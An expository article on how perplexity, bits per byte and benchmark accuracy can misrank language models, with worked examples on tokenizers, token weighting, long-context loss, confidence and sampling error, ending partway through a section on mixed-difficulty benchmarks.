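# Why perplexity and benchmark accuracy can misrank language models, and what controlled synthetic data offers instead

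## What perplexity and benchmark accuracy measure

Researchers most often use perplexity and benchmark accuracy to compare language models and choose between model designs. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions a model gets right, usually averaged over several tests. Because both are averages, they can rank model A above model B even when B is better at the specific skill the researchers care about.

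### Tokens, loss and perplexity

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be common words, pieces of rarer words, punctuation marks, or digits. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, often of 32,000 to 128,000 entries. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for each vocabulary entry being the next token.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training. The model processes a huge collection of text, today often trillions of tokens, while an optimisation procedure adjusts its internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) to give a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet had the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that produce a chat assistant. Architecture studies tend to test base models. Allen-Zhu (2025), in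 *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2, trained 64 models from scratch to compare designs and tested only base models, because a difference seen after the later stages could come from those stages and not from the design.

The loss, or cross-entropy, is the average over all N tokens of a text of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

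$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

For example, a model sees the first word of the sentence "Water boils at 100 degrees." and has to predict the rest. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | Minus the natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| boils | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| at | 0.50 | 0.693 |
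| 100 | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| degrees | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| . | 0.25 | 1.386 |

The last column adds up to about 6.21. Dividing by five gives a loss of 1.24, and exponentiating that gives a perplexity of 3.47. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three and a half equally likely tokens. Perplexity is 1 for a perfect predictor and 32,000 for a model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Lower is better for both loss and perplexity, and they always rank models in the same order.

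Perplexity depends on much besides the model. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measures perplexity on 546 kinds of English text and code and lists the conditions for a fair comparison, including that the training data must not contain the test text and that every model must handle long documents in the same way. The first few tokens in a model's input window are hard to predict because little text comes before them, so a model with a longer window has an advantage because it splits a long document into fewer windows.

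Formatting also affects perplexity as readily as content does. Magnusson and colleagues found that one model had a perplexity of 14 on the academic papers in one collection and 391,171 on the physics and mathematics papers in another, although the two sets of papers overlap in subject. They warn against treating a good fit to some kind of text as skill in its subject.

### Tokenizers and bits per byte

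Suppose a second model uses a tokenizer that splits "boils" and "degrees" into two tokens each, so the example has seven tokens to predict instead of five, but gives the sentence the same probability as before, 1 in 500. The total is still 6.21, but dividing it by seven gives a loss of 0.89 and a perplexity of 2.43. The two models therefore get very different perplexities even though they predict the sentence equally well.

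Differences between tokenizers are large enough to change how real models rank by perplexity. In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy ran models from five families on the same Wikipedia text. Mixtral's tokenizer produced 13.8% more tokens than Llama 3's. Qwen 3 30B-A3B had a lower raw perplexity than Llama 3.1 8B (6.256 against 6.404), but when Taylor and McCoy divided each model's total loss by the same number of tokens, Qwen's perplexity rose to 6.676 and the order reversed.

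The usual repair is to divide by something that belongs to the text. Bits per byte divides by the number of bytes (in plain English text, a letter, digit or space takes one byte) and uses logarithms to base 2:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

The predicted part of the example has 22 bytes, so both models score 0.41. The first factor can vary a lot. *Parameter Golf* (2026), an account of a contest for very small models, reports an average of about 2.4 bytes per token for a vocabulary of 1,024 entries and about 3.7 for one of 8,192. Perplexity per word, which Allen-Zhu reports for Wikipedia text, uses the same idea.

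*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte depends partly on the tokenizer, although many papers call it independent. If a model has learned nothing and gives every token in a vocabulary of size V the same probability, its bits per byte are the tokens per byte times log₂ V. A larger vocabulary lowers the tokens per byte and raises log₂ V, but the two changes do not cancel. On English web text, the product is lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000. Because the tokenizer turns common strings into single tokens, even a uniform guess over tokens favours common text.

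A better formula cannot remove the problem either. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no metric can give its best score only to the true distribution of text, give identical predictions identical scores, and also give all untrained models the same score. Bits per byte meets the first two conditions but not the third. It remains the right measure of how compactly a tokenizer and a model together encode a text, but using one tokenizer throughout is safer for comparing architectures, as Magnusson and colleagues also recommend.

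### How a benchmark turns probabilities into a score

On most multiple-choice benchmarks a base model writes nothing. Schaeffer and Koyejo give an item from ARC, a collection of school science questions, that asks which piece of safety equipment keeps mold spores out of the respiratory system. The options are safety goggles, breathing mask, rubber gloves and lead apron. In the cloze format, the evaluation program shows the model the question followed by "Answer:" and computes how probable each option's text would be as the continuation, by adding up the logarithms of its token probabilities:

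$$\log P(a \mid x) = \sum_{j} \log p(a_j \mid x, a_1,\dots,a_{j-1})$$

Here x is the prompt and a is one option. The option with the highest total counts as the model's answer. Every extra token lowers the total, which favours short options, so many tasks divide the total by the option's length. For example, if "breathing mask" had a total of −6.0 and "lead apron" had −5.5, the answer would be "lead apron". Dividing by the number of characters gives −0.43 and −0.55, which changes the answer to "breathing mask".

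The letter format instead lists the options after A, B, C and D in the prompt and compares only the probabilities of those letters. The model must also connect an answer with its label, which weaker models often cannot do. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) compares both formats on the harder part of ARC. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 50.1% in the cloze format to 72.4% in the letter format, while Falcon-7B's fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give.

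Such choices can overturn a ranking. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) scored six Norwegian models that differed only in their training data, using two setups that both look reasonable. One used the cloze format and accuracy. The other used answer letters and the probability of the right answer, and rescaled and averaged the tasks differently. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.6, where 1 means the same order and −1 the exact reverse, and the model that came first under one setup came last under the other.

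Accuracy also ignores most of what loss measures. When a model's probability for the right answer rises, its accuracy doesn't change until that answer overtakes the others. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the loss on a correct answer into two parts, the loss from producing any of the listed options and the loss from picking the right one among them. Only the second part affects accuracy. In 49 released models, changing the tokenizer mostly changed the first part. This helps explain why they found only a weak correlation between bits per byte and score in a separate set of models, which other researchers had made by training one network with 85 different tokenizers. The correlation was −0.30 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and practically zero on a grammar test.

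In a generative benchmark, the model writes out its answer. The program usually takes the most probable token at each step, extracts the answer from the resulting text with a pattern-matching rule, and compares it with a reference answer. A correct answer in an unexpected format can therefore be marked wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the later training stages, describes exact matching of written answers as standard for models that have gone through those stages, and probability scoring as more common for base models.

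Papers usually condense their benchmark results into one average. Many groups do this with the Language Model Evaluation Harness, or lm-eval, which Biderman and colleagues maintain. Allen-Zhu's "lm-eval" score is the mean of 13 accuracies, measured with no worked examples in the prompts. The tasks include MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a short passage), both parts of ARC, and several tests of everyday reasoning and reading. Each task has the same weight, so a 13-point rise on one task raises the average by one point.

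Random guessing gives an accuracy of about 50% on a task with two options and 25% on a task with four. Averaging raw accuracies across tasks does not correct for this difference, so some evaluators first rescale each accuracy y by its chance level b, as (y − b)/(1 − b). An accuracy of 75% then becomes 0.50 on the two-option task and 0.67 on the four-option task.

### Transformers, linear models and hybrids

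In a Transformer, the design behind most large language models, information passes from one token to another through attention. Each token produces three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. An attention layer compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and sums the values using those weights. The model stores a separate key and value for every earlier token, so it can still look up a name from 3,000 tokens back. The survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the stored keys and values grow with the length of the text, and that the number of comparisons needed to read a prompt grows with the square of its length.

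A linear model carries the past in a memory of fixed size. In gated linear attention (GLA), one of the simplest designs, the memory is a matrix S. At each token the layer fades the old matrix by a factor α and adds the new key k and value v, and it reads the memory out with the query q:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t) + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

Gated DeltaNet reads what the memory returns for the new key, then writes only the correction. Mamba2 derives its update from state-space models, a class of equations for systems that change over time. The computation per token stays the same however long the text becomes. In Allen-Zhu's linear models with 8 billion parameters, this memory holds about a million numbers in each block of the network, whether the input has a hundred tokens or ten thousand. But past tokens no longer have their own entries, so if the question comes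 at the end of a text, the model must already have kept the relevant detail.

Hybrids combine attention layers with layers that keep a running memory. Jamba and Qwen3-Next alternate the two kinds, and Falcon-H1 runs them side by side. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, explain why a hybrid should, in theory, be able to both copy text and follow changes in order. Attention is suited to copying, such as completing a long name that has already appeared in full. Layers with a running memory are suited to following changes, such as the values of variables in a program after two of them are swapped.

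### What makes a ranking misleading

A metric misranks two models when it ranks model A above model B but B is better at the ability people use the metric to measure. The difference in ability must be larger than seed variation, which is the change in a score when only the random initialisation or the order of the training data changes.

Whether a metric misranks models depends mostly on what it is taken to stand for. Among Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter models, Mamba2 has a lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than the plain Transformer, 9.36 against 9.60. But the Transformer recalls a fact from its input more reliably once 500 tokens of unrelated text surround the relevant statements. The perplexities correctly rank how well the two models predict Wikipedia, and they mislead only someone who takes them as a guide to recall. When two models both score at the level of guessing, the test has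 failed to rank them rather than misranked them, and the tie is not evidence that they are equally able.

Much of the confusion comes from using one number to answer three different questions. Loss directly measures one of the three things in question, which is how well each model predicts text, at least for text like the test text and subject to the caution about tokenizers.

Which model is more useful now depends on the tasks people use it for and on everything done to it after pretraining. Fine-tuning can make a model a much better assistant without improving its perplexity on unrelated text. Benchmarks measure usefulness more closely, but Biderman and colleagues stress that they stand in for broader abilities that are hard to define, and that hardly anyone cares about the score for its own sake.

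Comparing two released models trained on different data reveals little about which architecture is better at learning a given skill, because the effect of the data alone can outweigh that of the architecture. Allen-Zhu cites Nvidia runs that all used 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, but whose average on ten benchmarks was 60.1, 57.0 or 53.2 depending on the text collection used for training.

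Comparing carefully tuned models of equal size on equal data removes that problem but leaves another. In *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1, the predecessor of the 64-model study, Allen-Zhu (2025) points out that natural text mixes many skills, so a design can reach a lower loss early by memorising quickly and still reason poorly. Some skills are also so hard to learn from web text that neither of the designs being compared learns them in an affordable training run. Researchers therefore create synthetic pretraining tasks, generating the training data themselves to measure one skill at a time.

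## How an average loss hides rare and difficult tokens

Ordinary text contains far more common and predictable tokens than rare and difficult ones, and loss gives every token the same weight. The effect is easiest to see after sorting the tokens into groups. If group i makes up a share pᵢ of the tokens and the model's average loss on that group is Lᵢ, the total loss is

$$L = \sum_i p_i L_i$$

The formula only rearranges the ordinary average, so it holds for any grouping of the tokens. Each group's weight depends on how often its tokens appear in the test text, regardless of their importance, so a single comma counts as much as the digit that completes a calculation.

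In this invented example, 90% of the tokens are easy, 9% are medium and 1% are hard.

| Group | Share | Loss of A | Loss of B | A's share × loss | B's share × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1.50 | 1.52 | 1.350 | 1.368 |
| Medium | 9% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.270 | 0.270 |
| Hard | 1% | 4.00 | 2.50 | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| Total | 100% | | | 1.660 | 1.663 |

Model A has the lower average loss, and so the lower perplexity (5.26 against 5.28). But on the hard tokens, A's loss of 4.00 means it typically gives the right token a probability of about 2%, while B's loss of 2.50 corresponds to about 8%. On the easy tokens the two models are almost level, at 22.3% for A and 21.9% for B. There are 90 easy tokens for every hard one, so A's advantage of 0.017 in loss on the easy tokens outweighs B's advantage of 1.5 on the hard ones.

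A difference of 0.003 in total loss could well be seed variation, so a careful researcher might declare a tie, but that would be just as wrong about the hard tokens. If the three groups had equal weight, B's average loss would be clearly lower, at 2.34 against 2.83. Weighting by frequency is right for measuring how well a model compresses text, but poor for judging which model does better on hard material.

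### Loss by vocabulary entry and by domain

Real text is similarly lopsided. Magnusson and colleagues added up the loss of the 2023 model Pythia-7B for each entry in its vocabulary. On text from 100 websites, 5% of the entries produced roughly half of the total loss. These entries contribute so much because they occur so often, even though the model predicts them better than most.

A model can also fail badly on one kind of text while its average hardly changes. Magnusson and colleagues trained six one-billion-parameter models on about 150 billion tokens each, varying only the text collection. Three of the collections contained only filtered web pages, and the models trained on them did extremely badly on some kinds of text. One of these models had the perplexity of 391,171 on physics and mathematics papers mentioned earlier. The other two reached perplexities of 21,652 and 1,409 on files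 in Max, a programming language for music. On some kinds of text, the three models' perplexity rose during training. The three models whose collections also included curated sources improved much more steadily. All six models are now old, but few later studies have controlled the comparison so tightly.

A perplexity of 391,171 is a loss of 12.88, while a perplexity of 14 is a loss of 2.64. If one of 546 equally sized domains had the higher perplexity instead of the lower one, the average loss would rise by only 0.02. Averaging perplexities instead of losses would give that domain too much weight, because it alone would add more than 700 to the average and outweigh the other 545.

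The choice of test text can reverse a ranking. Magnusson and colleagues ranked their six models by perplexity on each of 16 sources of text and by accuracy on each of eight benchmarks. The correlation between the perplexity and HellaSwag rankings was −0.77 on one web collection and +0.94 on another collection. Six models are too few to establish which text predicts which benchmark, and the benchmark rankings were unstable, with an average correlation of only 0.51 between one training checkpoint and the next. Still, the result is evidence against treating perplexity on any single text as a general measure.

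### Repeated word pairs

Splitting the loss can also show where two architectures differ. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained Transformers and gated convolutions, which are attention-free designs that combine earlier tokens through filters set during training, on the same data. They then examined which tokens produced the gap in perplexity.

They separated out the tokens that a model could predict by recalling something from its input. If a text mentions "Tim Rice" and later repeats "Tim", a model with good recall should expect "Rice". A token counted if it completed a pair of neighbouring tokens that had already appeared in the same input and had occurred at most 1,250 times in the training data. This limit excludes pairs such as "of the", which a model can memorise during training. The group made up 6.4% of all tokens. The perplexities of four models with about 360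 million parameters were as follows.

| Model | All tokens | Repeated pairs (6.4%) | Other tokens (93.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |

To find how much of a gap falls on the repeated pairs, Arora and colleagues multiply the difference in loss on those tokens by their share of the text, and divide by the difference in total loss:

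$$\text{share of the gap} = \frac{p_{\text{repeat}}\,\Delta L_{\text{repeat}}}{\Delta L}$$

For RWKV, the difference from the Transformer on repeated pairs is 0.66, which contributes 0.042 to the total gap. The total is smaller than that, at 0.036, because RWKV predicted the other tokens slightly better than the Transformer did. Averaged over the gated convolutions, repeated pairs accounted for 82% of the gap.

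Perplexity ranked the Transformer first here, but it made a large difference in recall look small. On repeated pairs, the Transformer typically gave the right token a probability of 51%, and RWKV gave it 26%. A Transformer with 70 million parameters even beat a Hyena model with 1.4 billion on these tokens, with a perplexity of 2.41 against 3.43. If RWKV's loss on the other tokens had been another 0.04 lower, its total loss would have matched the Transformer's with no improvement in recall. Newer linear models have replaced these designs, and some, such as the Mamba2 model described earlier, have a lower perplexity than the Transformer but recall facts from their input less reliably.

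### Long texts

In long documents, the tokens of interest are often the few that depend on text thousands of tokens earlier. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, argued that low perplexity on a long text may show only that a model handles nearby text well. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this claim with measurements in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*

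Their method uses a strong model as an evaluator. For each token, the evaluator computes one probability from all the preceding text and another from roughly the last 4,096 tokens. The token counts as a key token if it passes two tests:

$$\ln\frac{p(x \mid \text{long context})}{p(x \mid \text{short context})} > 2, \qquad \ln p(x \mid \text{long context}) > -2$$

A token is key if the full text makes it more than about seven times as probable as the recent text alone does, and if its probability given the full text is above about 14%. Fewer than a tenth of tokens depend on distant text this strongly. LongPPL is the tested model's perplexity on the key tokens alone.

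Fang and colleagues measured the ordinary perplexity and LongPPL of nine models from 2023 and 2024 on 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens. They then compared the results with the models' scores on three long-text benchmarks, LongBench, LongEval and RULER. Low perplexity should go with high scores, so a good measure should have a correlation near −1. The correlations were −0.11, 0.31 and 0.33 for ordinary perplexity, and −0.97, −0.85 and −0.83 for LongPPL.

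The comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary perplexity, because raw perplexities are not comparable across tokenizers and the nine models use several. Mistral 7B and FILM-7B avoid this problem because they share a tokenizer. FILM-7B is a version of Mistral 7B with extra training on long inputs. Its ordinary perplexity was higher than Mistral's (4.54 against 4.33), but its LongPPL was lower (2.51 against 2.68). The extra training seems to have improved predictions of the tokens that need distant text and slightly worsened predictions of the rest, enough to raise the average loss.

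Distant text does help many other tokens a little. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that doubling the available context lowered the loss on more than 40% of tokens in almost every setting. This is compatible with Fang and colleagues' result, since they count only tokens with a large benefit. Perplexity can therefore fall on longer inputs through many small gains, and the drop can be as large as the difference between models. In *Rethinking Perplexity* (2026), Cheng, Wang and colleagues found that the perplexity of Qwen2.5-3B on web text fell from 13.07 with inputs of 1,024 tokens to 10.31 with inputs of 8,192, almost as low as the 10.17 of the much larger Qwen2.5-14B with inputs of 1,024.

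### Architectures that learn at different speeds

Full training runs are expensive, so researchers often train several candidate architectures for a short time and keep the one with the lowest loss. This is risky if the candidates learn easy and hard patterns at different speeds. Suppose models A and B in the first example are at this early stage, and A leads only because its architecture learns easy patterns faster. If further training brings both models to 1.45 on the easy tokens and changes nothing else, the overall loss becomes 1.615 for A and 1.600 for B. B then has the lower loss, but a researcher who stopped early would already have discarded it. Allen-Zhu gives Mamba-type models as an example of architectures that learn easy patterns faster at first.

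Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, measured such a difference in learning speed. They compared a Transformer with six hybrids that alternate full attention with a kind of layer that needs less computation. In three of the hybrids, these lighter layers attend only to the last 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens. In the other three, they keep a running memory. Qiao and colleagues trained each design at four small sizes, on 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter, then fitted a curve to the results and extrapolated it to a model of 480 million parameters.

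The seven loss curves nearly overlapped at every budget. The LongPPL curves were far apart at small budgets, where the 2,048-token hybrid was clearly worst, and moved closer together as training continued.

Qiao and colleagues attribute the slow start to how much of the useful context lies within the last 2,048 tokens. A hybrid with a window of that size can predict most tokens without its full-attention layers attending any further back, so training gives those layers little pressure to learn to do so. As evidence that the full-attention layers do eventually learn to use more distant context, Qiao and colleagues limited them to about 2,048 tokens at test time, and LongPPL rose sharply in every hybrid. The same limit on the more efficient layers made little difference.

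Judged by loss, these designs look equal at every stage of training. LongPPL is a better measure and reveals a real difference early on, but a researcher who stopped there might still reject the 2,048-token hybrid for a weakness that more training largely removes.

In another of their experiments, removing the position information from the full-attention layers of the 128-token hybrid barely changed its loss but improved retrieval after a full training run. In 220-million-parameter models trained on about 100 billion tokens, the average score on tests of finding a fact in a long text rose from 49.6 to 67.8, while the average on 19 short-text benchmarks fell from 38.0 to 37.9. All of these models have fewer than a billion parameters, so the pattern may differ at larger scales.

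### Confidence and accuracy

Loss can also misrank models on a set of equally important tokens, because it depends on how confident a model is as well as on how often it is right. Take a set of questions with two options each. Model C picks the right option 95% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of only 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for the truth when it is wrong. Model D is right 90% of the time and always gives its choice 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for the truth when it is wrong. Their losses are

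$$L_C = -0.95\ln 0.6 - 0.05\ln 0.4 = 0.53, \qquad L_D = -0.90\ln 0.9 - 0.10\ln 0.1 = 0.33$$

D makes twice as many mistakes as C and still has the lower loss. In one sense this is fair, because D's probabilities match how often it is right and C's do not. If C gave its choices a probability of 0.95 instead, its loss would fall to 0.20 with the same answers. Too much confidence can also give a more accurate model the higher loss. A model that is right 95% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 0.999 has a loss of 0.35, slightly higher than D's.

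Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, work out this trade-off in general. For a model with accuracy a that always gives its choice the same probability c, the loss is

$$L = -a\ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

If a second model has confidence c′, the accuracy a′ at which its loss equals the first model's is

$$a' = \frac{L + \ln(1-c')}{\ln(1-c') - \ln c'}$$

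Plotting a′ against c′ gives an equal-perplexity curve. A second model has a lower loss than the first if it lies above the curve and a higher loss if it lies below. The table shows the formula's results for two starting models.

| First model | Its loss | Accuracy needed at confidence 0.9 | Accuracy needed at confidence 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 50%, confidence 0.6 | 0.71 | 72% | 85% |
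| Right on 95%, confidence 0.6 | 0.53 | 81% | 89% |

A model with confidence 0.99 has a higher loss than a model that does no better than a coin toss, even if it is right 80% of the time. However, a model with the same confidence can have a lower loss than model C while being right five percentage points less often. As a model's confidence approaches 1, the accuracy it needs for a lower loss approaches 100%, whichever model it is compared with.

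Real models are more confident about some answers than others, so the curves don't describe them exactly. Veličković and colleagues therefore tested the idea by training a small Transformer to tell whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. They trained it on strings of up to 16 digits for 5,000 steps and saved a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, loss ranked the copies well, and its correlation with an accuracy score was −0.94. On strings of 128 digits the correlation was positive, so copies with higher loss tended to score higher. The copy with the highest score on these long strings had one of the worst losses and was among the most confident.

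This result comes from one small network on one artificial task, so it can't show how often such reversals happen in practice. Loss ranked the copies correctly on data like the training data but not on data unlike it, which suggests that reversals are more likely on unfamiliar data. A confident model is more likely to make mistakes there, and each mistake adds a lot to the loss.

### The proof about copying

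Veličković and colleagues also prove that a confident Transformer must make some mistakes that barely affect its perplexity. In their copying task, the model receives a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop symbol, and has to reproduce the string. It always outputs the more probable digit.

Suppose that, for some endless string α, the model correctly copies the first N digits for every N, giving each correct digit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is below one half. Then, by the theorem, for every sufficiently large N the model miscopies some other string β of length N, even though its loss on β is at most a tiny amount above −ln(1 − γ). If the model copies α with certainty, γ is zero, and its loss on the miscopied strings approaches zero as they get longer.

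The proof starts from a continuity theorem by Pasten and colleagues. The theorem applies to Transformers whose positional encoding meets a technical condition, which most common encodings do. For such a model, two inputs of equal length that end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of their positions must produce nearly the same output probabilities.

The string β is α with one digit flipped, so the two differ in only 1/N of their positions. When N is large enough, the model's probabilities for β are nearly the same as for α, so it still outputs α and gets the flipped digit wrong. The loss on that digit may be large, but it has an upper limit because the proof assumes that no probability falls below a fixed minimum. The average divides this loss by N, so its contribution approaches zero as N grows. For example, if the model gives the flipped digit a probability of one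 in a million, the loss on it is 13.8, which adds only 0.0014 to the average over 10,000 digits.

In terms of the weighted sum, the one digit that decides whether the copy is correct has a weight of 1/N.

Veličković and colleagues checked the prediction with strings of only 0s and strings of 0s ending in a 1. They used a small Transformer trained on the task and Google's released Gemma 3 4B model. As the strings got longer, the probability that both models assigned to the final 1 collapsed, while the losses on the two kinds of string moved closer together. The Gemma results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early.

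The theorem shows that a very low loss on a long text doesn't guarantee a correct output, but its scope is narrow. It requires a model that copies every initial stretch of some endless string, and it applies only to sufficiently long inputs. If the model samples each digit instead of choosing the most probable one, the conclusion still holds with high probability, but only while the chance of any accidental error over the whole string stays small. The theorem proves that such failures exist, but not how common they are. It also concerns one model's loss on two strings, so it doesn't show that perplexity puts two models in the wrong order.

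### What splitting the loss repairs

Reporting the loss separately for each group fixes the weighting problem. In the first example, a table with one row per group shows that B is better on hard tokens and lets readers choose how much weight to give each group. Weighting tokens differently during training can also change what a model learns. Fang and colleagues gave more weight to tokens that depend on distant text while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on books. After 100 steps, the model's accuracy on LongEval was 46%, compared with 24% using the ordinary loss. The gains were much smaller in some other setups, and training required about 80% more computation.

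Splitting the loss by token group does not separate confidence from accuracy within each group. It also requires more test data, because a group that makes up 1% of a 100,000-token sample has only 1,000 tokens.

The larger difficulty is that someone must know beforehand which tokens to group together. Magnusson and colleagues relied on existing labels, such as the website or programming language a text came from, but these describe where a text was found, not what a model must do to predict it. Arora and colleagues used exact repetition, which a program can detect easily. They point out that models often have to recall something in different words, which their rule misses.

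LongPPL uses an evaluator model instead of labels to select key tokens, so its scores depend on that evaluator. When Fang and colleagues used each model to select its own key tokens, eight of the nine scored between 1.64 and 1.75, and the measure no longer reflected their long-text ability. Even with strong evaluators, the choice of evaluator can change a close ranking. Qwen1.5-14B was ahead of Qwen2-7B when Qwen2-72B selected the tokens (2.90 against 2.96) and behind it when Mistral Large 2 did (2.80 against 2.73). The method also leaves out tokens that are too hard for the evaluator, because the evaluator must predict a token reasonably well for it to count as key.

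A token split designed for one purpose may also be worse than the plain average for another. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compares measures for ranking different ways of writing out reasoning steps. On Gemma-3 4B, ordinary perplexity had a correlation of 0.82, while two versions of LongPPL had 0.60 and 0.62, probably because the texts were too short for distant context to matter.

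Nobody has a comparably simple rule for reasoning. Web text isn't labelled with the number of reasoning steps each token requires, and a token that takes one model three steps to work out may take none if another model has memorised the answer.

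## How benchmark accuracy hides differences between models

Benchmarks avoid part of this labelling problem, because their writers can choose what each question tests and how hard it is. But a benchmark score is an average over a limited number of questions, usually from a single training run of each model. The worse model can therefore score higher by chance, because of the mix of questions, or because of the text either model happened to train on.

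### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only a few of the questions its writers could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool, so a different draw would give a different score. If a model would answer a share p of the pool correctly, the standard error of its score on n independent questions is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

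With 500 questions and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) = 0.022, or 2.2 points. About 95% of random draws of 500 questions give a score within two standard errors of the true accuracy, so a score of 60% is compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 56% to 64%. If two such models answer separate sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times as large, or 3.1 points. Their scores must differ by about 6 points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

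Usually both models answer the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores and leaves the difference much the same. Only the questions on which the models disagree then matter. If model A alone is right on a share b of the questions and model B alone on a share c, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

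Suppose model A scores 62% and model B scores 58% on the same 500 questions, with A alone right on 8% and B alone right on 4%. The standard error of the difference is 1.5 points, so A's 4-point lead is 2.6 standard errors and probably real. Someone who had only the two scores would calculate a standard error of 3.1 points and dismiss the lead as noise. Comparing the models question by question helps less when they disagree more. If A alone were right on 22% and B alone on 18%, the standard error would be 2.8 points.

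When a model writes its answers by sampling words at random, it can answer the same question differently each time, which adds another source of error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this error from the error due to the choice of questions. In paired comparisons of models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the choice of questions typically contributed less than half as much error as the randomness in the answers. Averaging several answers to each question can therefore make much smaller differences between models detectable.

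The formulas also assume that the questions are independent, but reading tests often ask several questions about one passage. Miller recommends computing the standard error from whole groups of related questions. If 500 questions come from 100 passages, and results on questions about the same passage have a correlation of 0.25, the standard error rises from 2.2 points to 3.1. Evaluations often seem to neglect such details. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

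### Seeds and checkpoints

Even an unlimited supply of questions would measure only the particular model that came out of one training run, so seed variation would remain.

In Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu measured how much scores vary between random seeds, using models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, a common size in academic architecture papers. Scores differed by up to 4 points on LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), 3 points on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and 1 to 3 points on similar tests. Scores varied more on tests with written answers, by up to 9 points on FDA and 8 on SWDE, which both ask for facts from a document, and by 3 to 5 points on the others. The variation was similar when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed.

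A two-point improvement from a single run at this scale is therefore weak evidence for a new design. But a small difference doesn't mean that a design has no effect. The benefit of Canon layers, small added components that mix neighbouring tokens, was mostly smaller than the variation between seeds at this scale but became measurable in larger runs.

Scores also change from one saved checkpoint to the next within a run. In Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu reports swings of 2 to 3 points on MMLU. These swings come from the model, since every checkpoint is tested on the same questions, and with about 14,000 questions the sampling error of a score is only about 0.4 points. A paper that reports only final checkpoints could credit an architecture with a two-point lead that depends on when training stopped.

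Repeating a large training run to measure seed variation takes a lot of compute, but checkpoints from a single run can be used to identify the noisy benchmarks. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained ten one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights and ten that differed only in data order. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these models also varied more over the last checkpoints of a single run, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order (1 would be a perfect linear relation). This does not show that scores vary equally between models and between checkpoints.

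One run of Allen-Zhu's largest models cost roughly $100,000, so he trained each design at two or three learning rates instead of repeating runs with different seeds. His summary tables give the best score on each task, which biases the scores slightly upward. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of two equally good runs is on average 0.56 points above a typical run, and the best of three is 0.85 points above it. Averaging over tasks does not remove this bias, because the bias raises every task's score. At his two smaller sizes, the linear models had three learning rates and the Transformers two, so the tables slightly favour the linear models. Allen-Zhu also publishes every run separately, so readers can check whether a difference between models depends on using the best scores.

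### Easy, medium and hard questions in one score

Misranking can happen without any noise. In this invented example, a benchmark has 60 easy, 30 medium and 10 hard questions.

| Questions | Solved by A | Solved by B | A's accuracy | B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 easy | 58 | 52 | 97% | 87% |
| 30 medium | 20 | 18 | 67% | 60% |
| 10 hard | 0 | 7 | 0% | 70% |
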